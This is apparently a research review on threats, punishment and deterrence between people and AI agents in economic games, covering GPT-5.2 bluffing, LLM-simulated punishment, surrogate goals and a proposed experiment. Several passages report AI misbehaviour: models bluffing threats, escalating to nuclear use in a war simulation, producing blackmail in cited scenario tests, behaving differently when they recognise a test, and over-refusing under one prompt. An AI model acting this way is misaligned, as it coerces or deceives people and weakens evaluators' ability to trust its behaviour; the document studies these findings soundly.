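The counts for each type of speaker imply that GPT-5.2 made about 544 of the 558 threats in that treatment and people made about 14. Even if all 14 human threats were among the 108 cases, GPT-5.2 must have defected in between 43% and 57% of its own. The result is evidence of how credible an AI's threats are, but it provides almost no evidence about people's threats to an AI. It happens to be close to the 43% of defied threats that people carried out in the Virginia deterrence game.

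The figure may also exaggerate how often GPT-5.2 bluffed. It covers threats made after a participant defected and before the next move. If the AI wrote that it would cooperate now but defect if the participant defected again, cooperating in that round would be consistent with its message but would count as a bluff. The figure also depends on who classifies the messages. The researchers used a program. In a smaller sample that two people had also classified, the program's labels gave a rate of 47% and the human labels 61%, each from about 20 cases.

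GPT-5.2 was much more reliable about cooperating than about punishing. Players in the two chat treatments, mostly the AI, kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did. After reading a few of its messages, a participant could reasonably have concluded that GPT-5.2 would reward cooperation but might not punish defection.

### What might make an AI's threat credible

Anger can make a person's threat more credible, but few people would expect a machine to feel angry. A machine might instead make its threats credible by showing people its code, acting consistently or building a reputation.

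Code that people can read would be the most direct of these, because it could work as a commitment device, but none of these experiments showed it to participants. Wang and colleagues did a weaker version of this when they told students in Zhejiang that they faced a fixed program, without telling them what rule it followed. This was not enough on its own, since students who played only 60 rounds did not learn to cooperate with the extorter. They also needed long experience, which might not have been necessary if they could have read the rule.

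The results with GPT-5.2 support this, because one conversation in which the AI could state its rule had more effect than several rounds of play without one. But a language model can say it will play tit-for-tat and then play something else, and an ordinary reader could not predict its behaviour from its code. Showing people the code is therefore more promising for simple scripted agents than for the systems people talk to.

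The evidence suggests that consistent punishment isn't enough to make people cooperate. The extortionate programs in the German experiment defected after every defection, yet fewer than 14% of the students were fully cooperative in the last ten rounds. The programs were less consistent in rewarding cooperation. After a student cooperated, the stronger extorter cooperated in the next round only 54% to 69% of the time. GPT-5.2 reliably rewarded cooperation, but it was doubtful whether it would punish defection, and people cooperated with it 84% of the time when they could talk. The games and participants were different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the experiments between people in which targets had reason to doubt that giving in would end the threat.

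S# was consistent in both respects, and people cooperated with it about as often as with each other. But Crandall and colleagues did not test a version that failed to do what it said it would, so its honesty may not have increased cooperation.

The machines in these experiments had no reputation in the usual sense, because no participant learned how they had treated other people. The nearest evidence is that people who played GPT-5.2 without chat seem to have learned from one game to the next, although the AI had no memory of earlier games. Both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. Participants may have come to expect that this kind of partner would cooperate first and retaliate if the participant didn't cooperate.

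An experiment between people suggests that a visible record of punishment might matter. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, had one player in each group play the prisoner's dilemma with two others. In some groups, this player could replace one of them with a waiting substitute after every ten rounds, and everyone saw all the decisions. Partners who cooperated half the time or less were replaced in 51% of cases, compared with 17% for the rest. Of the 29 players with this power, 13 became extorters, compared with 1 of the 17 without it. The extorters earned 27.1 cents per interaction, while their partners earned 16.1. Few partners resisted, and those who did were usually replaced soon afterwards.

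## Do language models punish, threaten and yield as people do?

If people play against a live model that fines them for no clear reason or gives in to every threat, they will respond to that behaviour, and the results will reveal little about how people treat AI in general. Researchers also use language models to simulate participants, for example to test a design before paying people to take part. This only works if the simulated players respond to punishment roughly as people do.

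### Fines that lower contributions

Teo ran the usual public goods game with simulated groups of four, ten rounds and fines at the three-to-one rate. The players were versions of Qwen 2.5, a family of models anyone can download, with from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the human data Teo used for comparison, fines raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. In the simulated groups, fines lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

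The last two columns show how much more punishment a player received for each extra token contributed. A positive number means the simulated players fined high contributors more than low contributors.

| Model size (billions) | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Change | Targeting, all rounds | Targeting, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
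| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Part of the difference comes from how contributions change without fines. People in the comparison data contributed about 0.91 tokens less each round, so there was a decline for fines to prevent. The simulated players' contributions stayed flat or rose. They could still have contributed much more, but fines did not make them do so.

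Three of the models fined high contributors more, as did students in some of the cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied. Teo calls this a reflex because it appeared in the first round, when no player had an earlier fine to avenge. That fits the 1.5-billion and 14-billion models, but the 7-billion model fined low contributors more in that round. Teo also warns that the results on whom the models fine change with the wording of the instructions.

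There was almost no retaliation. The correlation between the fines a player received in one round and those it imposed in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Teo takes this as a difference between models and people, but the printed prompts suggest a simpler explanation. The prompt for the punishment decision lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier fines, and the prompts for the contribution decision don't mention a punishment stage. If the simulated players saw nothing else, they could not have taken revenge and had little reason to fear a fine. The program that read their answers also recorded a zero for any it couldn't interpret, which would tend to weaken a correlation.

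*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran a similar game with twelve downloadable models from several families and also found that fines often backfire. When players could punish, final contributions fell in four of the nine models with enough data, by up to 53% of what players had to spend. In the median model, players bought punishment in 97% of games. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on punishment (rank correlation −0.84), but the punishment may not have caused the falls, because lower contributions also give players more free-riding to punish. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B never punished anyone, and having the option made no difference to their contributions.

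In Bin Tareaf's game without fines, eight of eleven models made first-round contributions close to the human average, but none of them matched it by the last round. A researcher who piloted a punishment experiment on these models could easily have predicted an effect in the wrong direction.

### Punishing on someone else's behalf

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, compared people and models as outside observers of an unfair split. The models were GPT-3.5 and o3-mini from OpenAI, and V3 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers recruited 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and had each model simulate one player per participant, using that person's age, gender and questionnaire scores.

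In each of 60 rounds, one player divided 30 points with another. The split was either equal or favoured the divider, up to 20 to 10. An observer had 10 points and could pay a set price, between 0 and 9 points, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. Observers also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, after seeing the split and again after deciding whether to pay.

People punished more often as the split became less equal and less often as the price rose. The models accepted a split of 15 to 15 but punished 16 to 14 almost as readily as 20 to 10, so they seemed to follow a much simpler rule. They also punished more often overall, with odds about 12 times as high as people's for o3-mini and about 45 times as high for R1. Price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher.

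The price of punishment may have mattered less to the simulated players because they had nothing to lose, although the people had very little to lose either. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the most expensive punishment cost a person about one US cent.

Liu and colleagues then estimated how much each factor helped predict a decision. For people, the fairness of the split contributed 34%, the price 31% and the pleasantness of their feelings 21%. For o3-mini and R1, pleasantness contributed most, at 43% and 41%. As the price rose, emotion became less important to people but more important to the two reasoning models.

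Asking for these ratings made both people and models punish more. Liu and colleagues conclude that models use something like emotion to make decisions. But a language model tends to produce text that fits what it has already written, so once it has described an unfair split as very unpleasant, punishment is the consistent next step, whether or not anything inside the model resembles anger. Asking a live model how it feels during an experiment may therefore change how it plays.

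In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) tried to reproduce Jillian Jordan and colleagues' experiment on punishment as a sign of trustworthiness, using players simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. An observer saw someone keep all of a $10 endowment and could pay $2 to take $6 away from that person. Another player, who knew what the observer had done, then decided how much money to entrust to the observer.

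Without further instructions, all the observers punished. Their decisions varied only when the researchers gave each one a persona, with a background and personality traits, and had it describe how it weighs fairness against its own payoff. With personas, 64.8% punished when the second player would find out and 48.9% when the decision was private.

The second players did not trust punishers more than others until the researchers also prompted them to consider what kind of person they were dealing with. With that prompt, they sent punishers 50% of their money and non-punishers 41%. People in the original experiment sent 62% and 45%. The amounts people sent to punishers also varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points, compared with 13 for the model.

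Cross and colleagues added components to the simulation until it reproduced the human results, so the match is not independent evidence that GPT-4o behaves like people. The drop in punishment in private is more useful because they did not tune the simulation to produce it, and they offer it as a prediction to test on people. But the overall rate of punishment probably depends heavily on the personas, since every observer punished when the personas were left out.

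### Do newer models behave differently?

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, an early test of retaliation, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play repeated games with each other, with simple programs and with people. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner had defected once, unless the researchers told it that the partner could make mistakes. This heavily punishes the first defection, but a partner who has already defected gains nothing by cooperating again.

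GPT-5.2 seems more forgiving than GPT-4, since it played much like tit-for-tat against people. However, its games had no fixed end, while GPT-4's did, so the difference may not be due only to the model. Anwar and Georgalos also cite earlier evidence that GPT-4 did not adjust to how likely a game was to continue, although that likelihood strongly affects how much people cooperate.

Newer models show no single trend. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it shifted between generations of models. The benchmark *CoopEval* found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first. The older ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment did the opposite, so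 results from one model may not hold for its successors.

Training a model to reason may make it give more weight to its own payoff. The two reasoning models in Liu and colleagues' experiment responded more to price than the other two did, which made them more like people. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), models played a public goods game and could choose between a group with fines and rewards and a group with neither. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model without reasoning training, joined the first group up to 99% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini joined it 28% of the time. If this pattern holds, reasoning could turn a model that punishes too much into one that hardly punishes.

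By late 2026, the models in these punishment experiments were all old or small, so none of the experiments measured how readily the strongest current models pay to punish.

How a model plays also depends on details that shouldn't matter. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma in the opposite order, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points. Models may also recognise a famous game from their training data. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test, particularly if the scenario is unlike their normal use.

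### When do models give in?

An ultimatum offer tests both yielding and punishing. Bin Tareaf offered models 10 to 50 points out of 100 in two versions of the game. One was the standard game. In the other, the responder earned 40 points by rejecting, and so should have rejected any lower offer.

Only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, set its threshold correctly in the second version. It is a small model and the only one with reasoning training. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 rejected almost everything in the standard game. In Bin Tareaf's comparison data, people reject about 16% of offers on average. A mix of models that always accept and models that always reject could produce the same average, even though no model in it behaves like a typical person.

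Newer models have mostly not complied with each other's open threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, and on each turn a model announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

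Across Payne's 21 games, threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. Conflict sped up when both sides found each other's statements credible. Payne did not run the same simulation with people, so the results don't show that models are more stubborn than people would be in these roles. Every game also ended with a winner, and the models may have treated giving way as losing.

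GPT-5.2 appeared passive and won none of its games without a deadline, but it won 75% of those with one, where it was willing to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. A model that looks unthreatening in an experiment may therefore behave very differently if the experimenter adds a time limit.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report by Lynch and colleagues that models have also produced blackmail in scenario tests outside games. In the 2026 paper's own tests, instructing one model to coerce another had much smaller effects than instructing it to deceive.

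### Surrogate goals

If people or other AI agents threaten a model, its owner might want to make those threats less harmful. One proposal is to give the model a surrogate goal, an added aim that draws threats towards something harmless. Tobias Baumann described the idea in 2017, and *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experimental test of it.

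In one example, Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking him if he stays. Bob can instruct his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about Alice spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and her threat works just as well. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

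The payoffs in Clifton's threat game show why this could help Bob without hurting Alice. Giving in costs the target 5 and earns the threatener 5, while carrying out the threat costs them 10 and 2. Suppose the agent gives in to 70% of threats and Alice always carries out the rest:

- With the ordinary threat, Bob loses 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 6.5 on average.
- With the surrogate threat, he loses 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5.
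- Alice gains 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.9 in both cases.

This depends on the agent giving in equally often to both kinds of threat. If it gave in to only 40% of surrogate threats, Alice would gain 0.8 from making one, so she would go back to threatening Bob directly. If it gave in to 90%, she would gain 4.3, and Bob would have made threats more profitable.

Even a perfect match gives Alice no reason to switch, because both threats earn her the same amount. To give her one, Bob could make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the ordinary threat. But if Alice doesn't understand the arrangement and threatens him directly, this changes how his agent responds to her, possibly for the worse. A surrogate goal, like a threat, also has to be credible, so Alice must believe that the agent cares about burned money.

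### Can a language model adopt one?

The difficulty is that a capable model may notice that burning Alice's money hurts nobody on its side, and refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues compared four ways of preventing this:

- A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, teaches the model to answer surrogate threats with the responses it would give to ordinary threats.
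- A three-step method uses separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching ordinary threat and respond to the translation.
- The fourth method is the same, except that the researchers fine-tune a model to do the translation.

In the three-step method, the model that makes the decision receives only the translated threat. It isn't told that the real threat is harmless, so its decision can't depend on that.

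The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they then checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn as much money as spreading the rumours would cost. Each scenario also has a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas, which the model should ignore.

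The main measure compares how often the original model gives in to the ordinary threat with how often the modified model gives in to the surrogate threat. The researchers sampled 20 responses for each scenario, squared the difference between the two rates and averaged the squared differences across scenarios, correcting for sampling error. A value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

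They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, such as a bush fire. A model with a well-designed surrogate goal should respond to these as it did before it had the goal, rather than try to prevent any burning of money.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other methods | Just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, more than 10 without |
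| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4 in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects.

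GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on answers from the stronger GPT-4 worked less well than fine-tuning it on its own answers.

A more basic problem was that, in early trials without surrogate goals, some models never gave in to any threat, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that models gave in to pointless threats because people in the training data rarely make them, so making a threat suggests that the target would mind. The researchers rewrote the models' instructions until the answers varied more and the models mostly ignored pointless threats. The experiments therefore show that a model can transfer its response from one threat to another, but they are poor evidence of how models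 respond to threats without such instructions.

The experiments also had no real threatener, so they did not test whether a person or another AI would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The models were fine-tuned in April 2024, so they are old too.

The scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing. A real agent might answer a threat of hostile advertising by running its own advertisements, but a threat to burn money has no obvious equivalent response. Many current agents also keep a record of everything they have read, which would make it harder to hide the original threat from the agent when it decides.

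## How should a new experiment on threats between people and AI be run?

None of the experiments described so far compares a threat from an AI with the same threat from a person while controlling whether the threatener can back down. A fairly simple study could do this by taking one version of the Virginia deterrence game, replacing the free messages with one fixed sentence, and varying who sends the sentence and whether it is binding.

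### The game and its four conditions

The first mover, who receives the threat, is always a person. If the first mover shares, they get $7 and the second mover gets $13. If the first mover grabs, the second mover can either accept, which gives the first mover $17 and the second mover $3, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. In Virginia, messages raised the rate of sharing in this version from 35% to 63%, so the rate has room to rise or fall if a threat works better or worse than usual.

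The second mover is another participant in two of the conditions and a live model in the other two. Each person plays once, as follows:

1. The first mover estimates the chance that the second mover would punish a grab.
2. The second mover sends the sentence "If you choose B, I will choose D" or sends nothing.
3. The first mover gives his estimate again.
4. He chooses A (share) or B (grab).
5. After a grab, the second mover chooses C (accept) or D (punish). In the binding conditions, the software makes this choice for any second mover who sent the sentence, and it always chooses D.

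Both players know these rules in advance. The AI's earnings go to a person who makes no decisions, and the human player learns this from the instructions, because people treat a machine differently when nobody receives its money.

Using a live model usually reduces the experimenter's control, but very little here. The first mover sees only the fixed sentence before he chooses, so he can't react to the model's style or to how often it follows through on what it said. This would change if he played several rounds.

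### What each comparison would show

The main outcome is how often first movers share after receiving the threat.

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Person or AI, not binding | People doubt one threatener more, or are less willing to give in to it |
| Person or AI, binding | People are less willing to give in to one of them, since punishment is certain |
| Binding or not, same threatener | Doubt about the threat reduces sharing |
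| Whether doubt reduces sharing more for the AI | The AI's threats are less credible than a person's |

Suppose 60% of participants share after a person's non-binding threat and 45% after the AI's, while 85% share after a binding threat from either. Doubt that the threat will be carried out then reduces sharing by 25 percentage points for the person and 40 for the AI, so the AI's threats are less credible. If only 70% shared after the AI's binding threat, doubt would reduce sharing by 25 points for both. The AI's threats would then be as credible as the person's, but participants would resist them more.

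The binding conditions also measure costly punishment of the threatener. A first mover who grabs despite a binding threat gives up $7 to cost the second mover $13. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, sharing is worth 7 − 6α to him, where α is how strongly he dislikes being behind, so he defies the threat only if α exceeds 7/6. Few people are likely to dislike being behind that much, so frequent defiance would point to anger or a wish to resist threats.

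Two more groups, one with each type of second mover, should play a version in which no messages can be sent. First movers who receive no message in the main conditions are a poor baseline, because they know the second mover could have threatened them and didn't.

Random matching makes comparisons between first movers fair, because chance decides who meets a threatening partner. Second movers choose whether to threaten, so their behaviour is harder to interpret. In the 2025 draft by Dufwenberg and colleagues, second movers who sent more threats also described themselves as more willing to punish unfair treatment and less inclined to assume that people mean well.

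This design covers only AI threats against people. Studying people's threats against AI would require a live model as the first mover, because a scripted agent responds to threats however the experimenter programmed it to.

### What participants should read

The instructions should use neutral letters for the options, as the Virginia ones did, and never call the message a threat. They should be identical in all conditions except for the sentences describing the second mover and the binding rule. A short test should then check that participants understand what happens after a grab.

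A new experiment should take care over how it describes the AI to participants. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026), 1,395 people competed in auctions where both bidders paid their final bids but only the higher bidder won a prize of 100 points. Participants faced a person, an AI trained to imitate people or an AI trained to play well against them. The researchers told participants which type of opponent they faced, told them it was equally likely to be either of two types, or told them nothing about its type. Every description was true, and most types of opponent appeared under several descriptions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the description from that of the opponent's play.

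In the auction, the median price rose by 6.7 points when participants read that their opponent was or might be human, whoever the opponent actually was. It fell by 8.8 points when they read that the opponent might be an AI trained to play optimally. Calling the opponent just "an AI" had no detectable effect. This kind of auction tests who will give up first, so similar wording could well affect how people respond to threats. In the new experiment, participants should therefore be told that they are playing "an AI", with no description of its aims, and a separate group should get a second description.

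Timing can also give participants unintended information, as the longer chats with the AI may have done in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment. Ferraz and Houf trained their agents to respond at human speed, but the agents still took a median of 1.07 seconds to bid, compared with 0.68 seconds for people. If the messages use a fixed sentence, the software can hold each one until the same moment.

The experimenter should also randomly assign people to conditions within each session, so that differences between places or dates can't explain the results.

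### Why second movers should respond to a real grab

Under the strategy method, the second mover would say in advance whether she would punish a grab, and the software would carry out her answer. This is cheaper because every second mover gives an answer, even if her partner shares. But it prevents her from backing down after a grab, so it removes the difference between binding and non-binding threats that the experiment is meant to study.

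Advance answers are also often harsher than reactions to a real grab, even though they miss any anger that the grab would provoke. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method*, compared acceptance rates in 50 ultimatum experiments. Responders accepted about 20 percentage points more often when they reacted to an actual offer than when they decided in advance. The gap shrank to about 10 points when the researchers gave larger experiments more weight, and it was no longer significant when they weighted experiments by citations. The experiments also differed in other ways, but in Chen and Schonger's own three-player prisoner's dilemma, where players could pay to reduce each other's earnings, players also deducted more when they decided in advance.

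People may state harsher rules in advance than they would follow, because a rule costs them money only if the situation arises. Anger in the moment would instead make them punish more than they had said they would. Researchers therefore can't correct for the strategy method, which asks people for their rules in advance, by assuming that it always understates punishment.

Waiting for a real grab yields few punishment decisions to observe if the threats succeed. If 260 first movers receive a non-binding threat and 60% share, only 104 second movers face a grab. If those second movers punish as often as the Virginia players who had made threats (43%), there will be about 45 punishments.

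Asking second movers how likely they are to punish helps fill this gap. In an experiment in Virginia, their stated probability of punishing correlated at 0.73 with what they did. They must stay free to change their minds, and questions about anger should come after the decision, because rating their feelings beforehand can make them more likely to punish.

### Measuring beliefs before and after the message

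The first estimate shows how likely people think an AI is to punish when it has said nothing. The difference between the two estimates shows how much the threat changed that belief. A first mover who cares only about money should share if his second estimate is above 59%.

In the binding conditions, the correct second estimate is 100%. If the average is only 80%, some participants misunderstood the rule or doubted that the software would follow it, and researchers could no longer treat these conditions as free of doubt.

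Paying a flat amount for these answers, as in Virginia, is safer than paying for accuracy, which would give second movers who had predicted punishment an extra reason to punish. To encourage careful answers, Dufwenberg and colleagues invited participants to tick a box pledging to answer as well as they could.

The questions may influence the game by making first movers think about punishment before they receive the message. To check this, the experimenter could question half of the first movers only after the message.

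Even with good measurements, it is hard to prove that a threat works by changing beliefs. When Dufwenberg and colleagues accounted for first movers' estimates of how likely punishment was, the estimated effect of threats on sharing fell by only about a sixth. The effect stopped being significant once they also accounted for first movers' plans to share, but this is weak evidence because planning to share is almost the same as sharing. The binding conditions provide better evidence because the experimenter, rather than the participant, determines whether the threat is certain.

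### How many participants it would take

Punishment is often so rare that even large experiments can't reliably measure differences in it. In Makovi and colleagues' public goods game, players used about 2% of their opportunities to punish in groups labelled human and 4% in groups labelled machine.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs roughly

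*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent decisions in each condition. For 2% and 4%, this is about 1,140.

Each group of four in that experiment had 240 opportunities to punish, so five groups per label might seem enough. But decisions within a group are not independent, since one angry player or one free-rider can cause many fines. If the correlation between decisions in the same group is ρ (rho), the required number grows by a factor of

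1 + (240 − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.05, the factor is 12.95, and each label needs 1,140 × 12.95 / 240, or about 62 groups. The published experiment had 81 groups in its punishment condition, about 40 per label. Under the same assumptions, it had around a 62% chance of detecting the difference.

The number of groups needed depends heavily on ρ, which is only a guess here. With a ρ of 0.01, 17 groups per label would be enough, while a ρ of 0.20 would require 232. The money is better spent on more groups than on more rounds. At a ρ of 0.05, the 240 decisions in a group contain about as much information as 18.5 independent ones, and doubling the number of rounds would raise this only to 19.2.

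The proposed threat experiment avoids much of this problem because each person plays once and sharing is common. In the earlier example, where the sharing rates were 60%, 45%, 85% and 85%, detecting the 15-point gap between the two non-binding threats would take about 170 threatened first movers per condition. Detecting the AI's credibility problem, which depends on all four rates, would take about 260 per condition.

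Not every second mover will send a threat. In Virginia, 54% of messages contained one, which suggests about 480 pairs in each human condition. GPT-5.2 threatened in almost every opening conversation with participants, so about 270 first movers might be enough in each AI condition. The total is roughly 2,500 people, not counting the groups without messages and the people who receive the AI's earnings. People may send binding threats less often, which would raise the total.

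Researchers should also decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, because a non-significant result doesn't show that people treat the two threateners alike. Even a large sample may not rule out a difference that matters. Before data collection, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* set its smallest effect of interest at 0.20 standard deviations, about £0.071 per round. With 2,234 participants, it still narrowly failed to rule out an effect of that size between autonomous AI agents and AI delegates (p = 0.051).

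### Keeping a live model under control

The model's version matters little for first movers who see only a fixed sentence, but it matters for whether the AI threatens and whether it follows through. Anwar and Georgalos used a date-stamped version of GPT-5.2 with a fixed reasoning setting so that the model stayed the same throughout. Others can repeat such an experiment only while the company keeps that version available. Researchers should therefore save the full instructions, every response, the settings, the response times and any failed requests, so that others can check what the model did even if they can't run it again.

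Researchers should test the prompt separately. Teo gave simulated players the same costly fine under four names (deduction, fee, points and punishment) to separate the effect of the word from that of the cost. In the threat experiment, researchers could vary the names and order of the options and report how often the model threatens and punishes under each version. They should choose the final prompt before recruiting anyone, because otherwise they could pick whichever one produces the most interesting threats.

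The model may also have learned the deterrence game, or the closely related ultimatum game, from its training data. *General Social Agents (2025)* tested simulated players on new three-player games whose exact payoffs, as far as its researchers knew, had never appeared in an experiment with public data. In most of these games, people split fairly evenly between the two options, while the unadjusted model strongly favoured one. Humanlike play in a famous game is therefore weak evidence of how a model would play an unfamiliar one. Testing the model with several new sets of payoffs would show whether its threats depend on the incentives or on examples in its training data.

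Free conversation would be more realistic than a fixed sentence, but researchers would have to decide which messages count as threats. In a check by Anwar and Georgalos, two human coders gave the same label to 77% of statements about strategy. A compromise is to run the fixed-sentence experiment first and add a smaller group with free chat. Alekseev and Strobel similarly recommend combining designs when no single type of AI experiment suits the question.

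### Making sure the participants are people

An experiment of this size would probably have to run online, where some participants may use AI to answer. If 10% of first movers handed their decisions to an AI that ignored who sent the threat, a true difference of 15 points would appear as 13.5, and the experiment would need about 23% more people to detect it. If second movers used AI undetected, some first movers in the human condition would be facing an AI, even though the experimenter had not lied.

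How often participants use AI to answer depends on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that under 10% of survey responses on Prolific were AI-assisted, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They recommend recording keystrokes, which can reveal pasted text. But their surveys asked for written answers. A participant has much less reason to use AI for a single choice between A and B, and keystrokes would reveal little about such a choice.

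Xu and Malkin saw no participants using agents that operate a web browser by themselves, but such agents are a greater threat to a game because they could complete the whole session. According to *Generative Gap Filling (2026)*, Çelebi and colleagues found that 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Such checks may not work for long. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate (2026)* tested detection methods on nine agents, and judging by its title, the problem is getting harder to mitigate.

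*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated (2026)* reports that few submissions are AI-assisted, but that those submissions are routinely approved. A smaller laboratory session, where participants can see that other people are in the room, would show whether the online results depend on who was really answering.

### Small stakes and ethical limits

In this experiment, a participant who defies a threat can lose $7. That is enough for the choice to matter to them, but the results would be weak evidence of how people would respond to an AI that threatened their savings or their country's electricity supply. The difference between responses to human and AI threats may generalise to higher stakes better than the sharing rates themselves, but even this is uncertain. If people think an AI cares mainly about money, they may find its threat even less credible when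 carrying it out would cost $300 instead of $3.

Researchers could multiply the payoffs by ten for some participants. Each pair would then divide $200, and 480 pairs would cost up to $96,000 per condition. Running the experiment where wages are lower would be cheaper, but would change the country along with the stakes. Paying only one pair in ten, at the larger amount, would keep the budget the same, but participants would know that they probably wouldn't be paid for their decisions.

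Ethical rules limit the stakes. An experimenter can let one player threaten to destroy money that the other hopes to earn, but shouldn't let an AI threaten a participant's job, reputation or personal data. Participants should know before they agree to take part that another player may reduce their bonus. They should also have a guaranteed payment and be able to leave without losing it.

The fixed sentence prevents abuse, which is harder to rule out with free-form messages. In Virginia, the experimenters monitored messages and could withhold payment from anyone who revealed who they were. With a live model, software should check each message before the participant sees it, because apologizing afterwards doesn't undo the fear a threat causes. These precautions make the threat milder than many real ones, so the experiment can't measure how people behave when they are truly afraid.

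### Would the result hold elsewhere, or in five years?

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier American experiments on exploiting AI, this time with 600 people in Japan. The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Decision | Japan: human partner | Japan: AI partner | US: human partner | US: AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
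| Trust game, first player | 68% | 79% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

In the trust game, the gap between how second players treated human and AI partners was much smaller in Japan than in the United States, and in Japan it was not statistically significant. The difference between the countries was significant in this game, but the evidence for it from the prisoner's dilemma was weaker.

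People in Japan who exploited the AI also felt guiltier about it, rating their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. Guilt may have restrained people in Japan, but the researchers measured it only after the game, so they can't show that it affected anyone's choice.

By the researchers' own estimate, the experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap in Japan as large as the one they observed, so the results don't prove that people there treat AI and humans alike. The researchers also use "culture" to mean country of residence, so the difference between countries could come from language, economic conditions or something else. Neither game involved a threat, and people who feel guilty about exploiting an AI might be more willing to give in when it threatens them, or might get angrier.

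The threat experiment should therefore run in at least two countries at the same time, with the same software and translated instructions. Testing in one country can't show whether a result holds elsewhere. For example, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* also reports that fair AI agents succeeded with students in China, but this could be due to the agents, the students or both.

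Attitudes may also change over time. Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data between June and August 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so many participants had probably never had a conversation with a capable AI. Later experiments used different games, partners and descriptions, so comparing them with the 2021 results can't show how much attitudes have changed.

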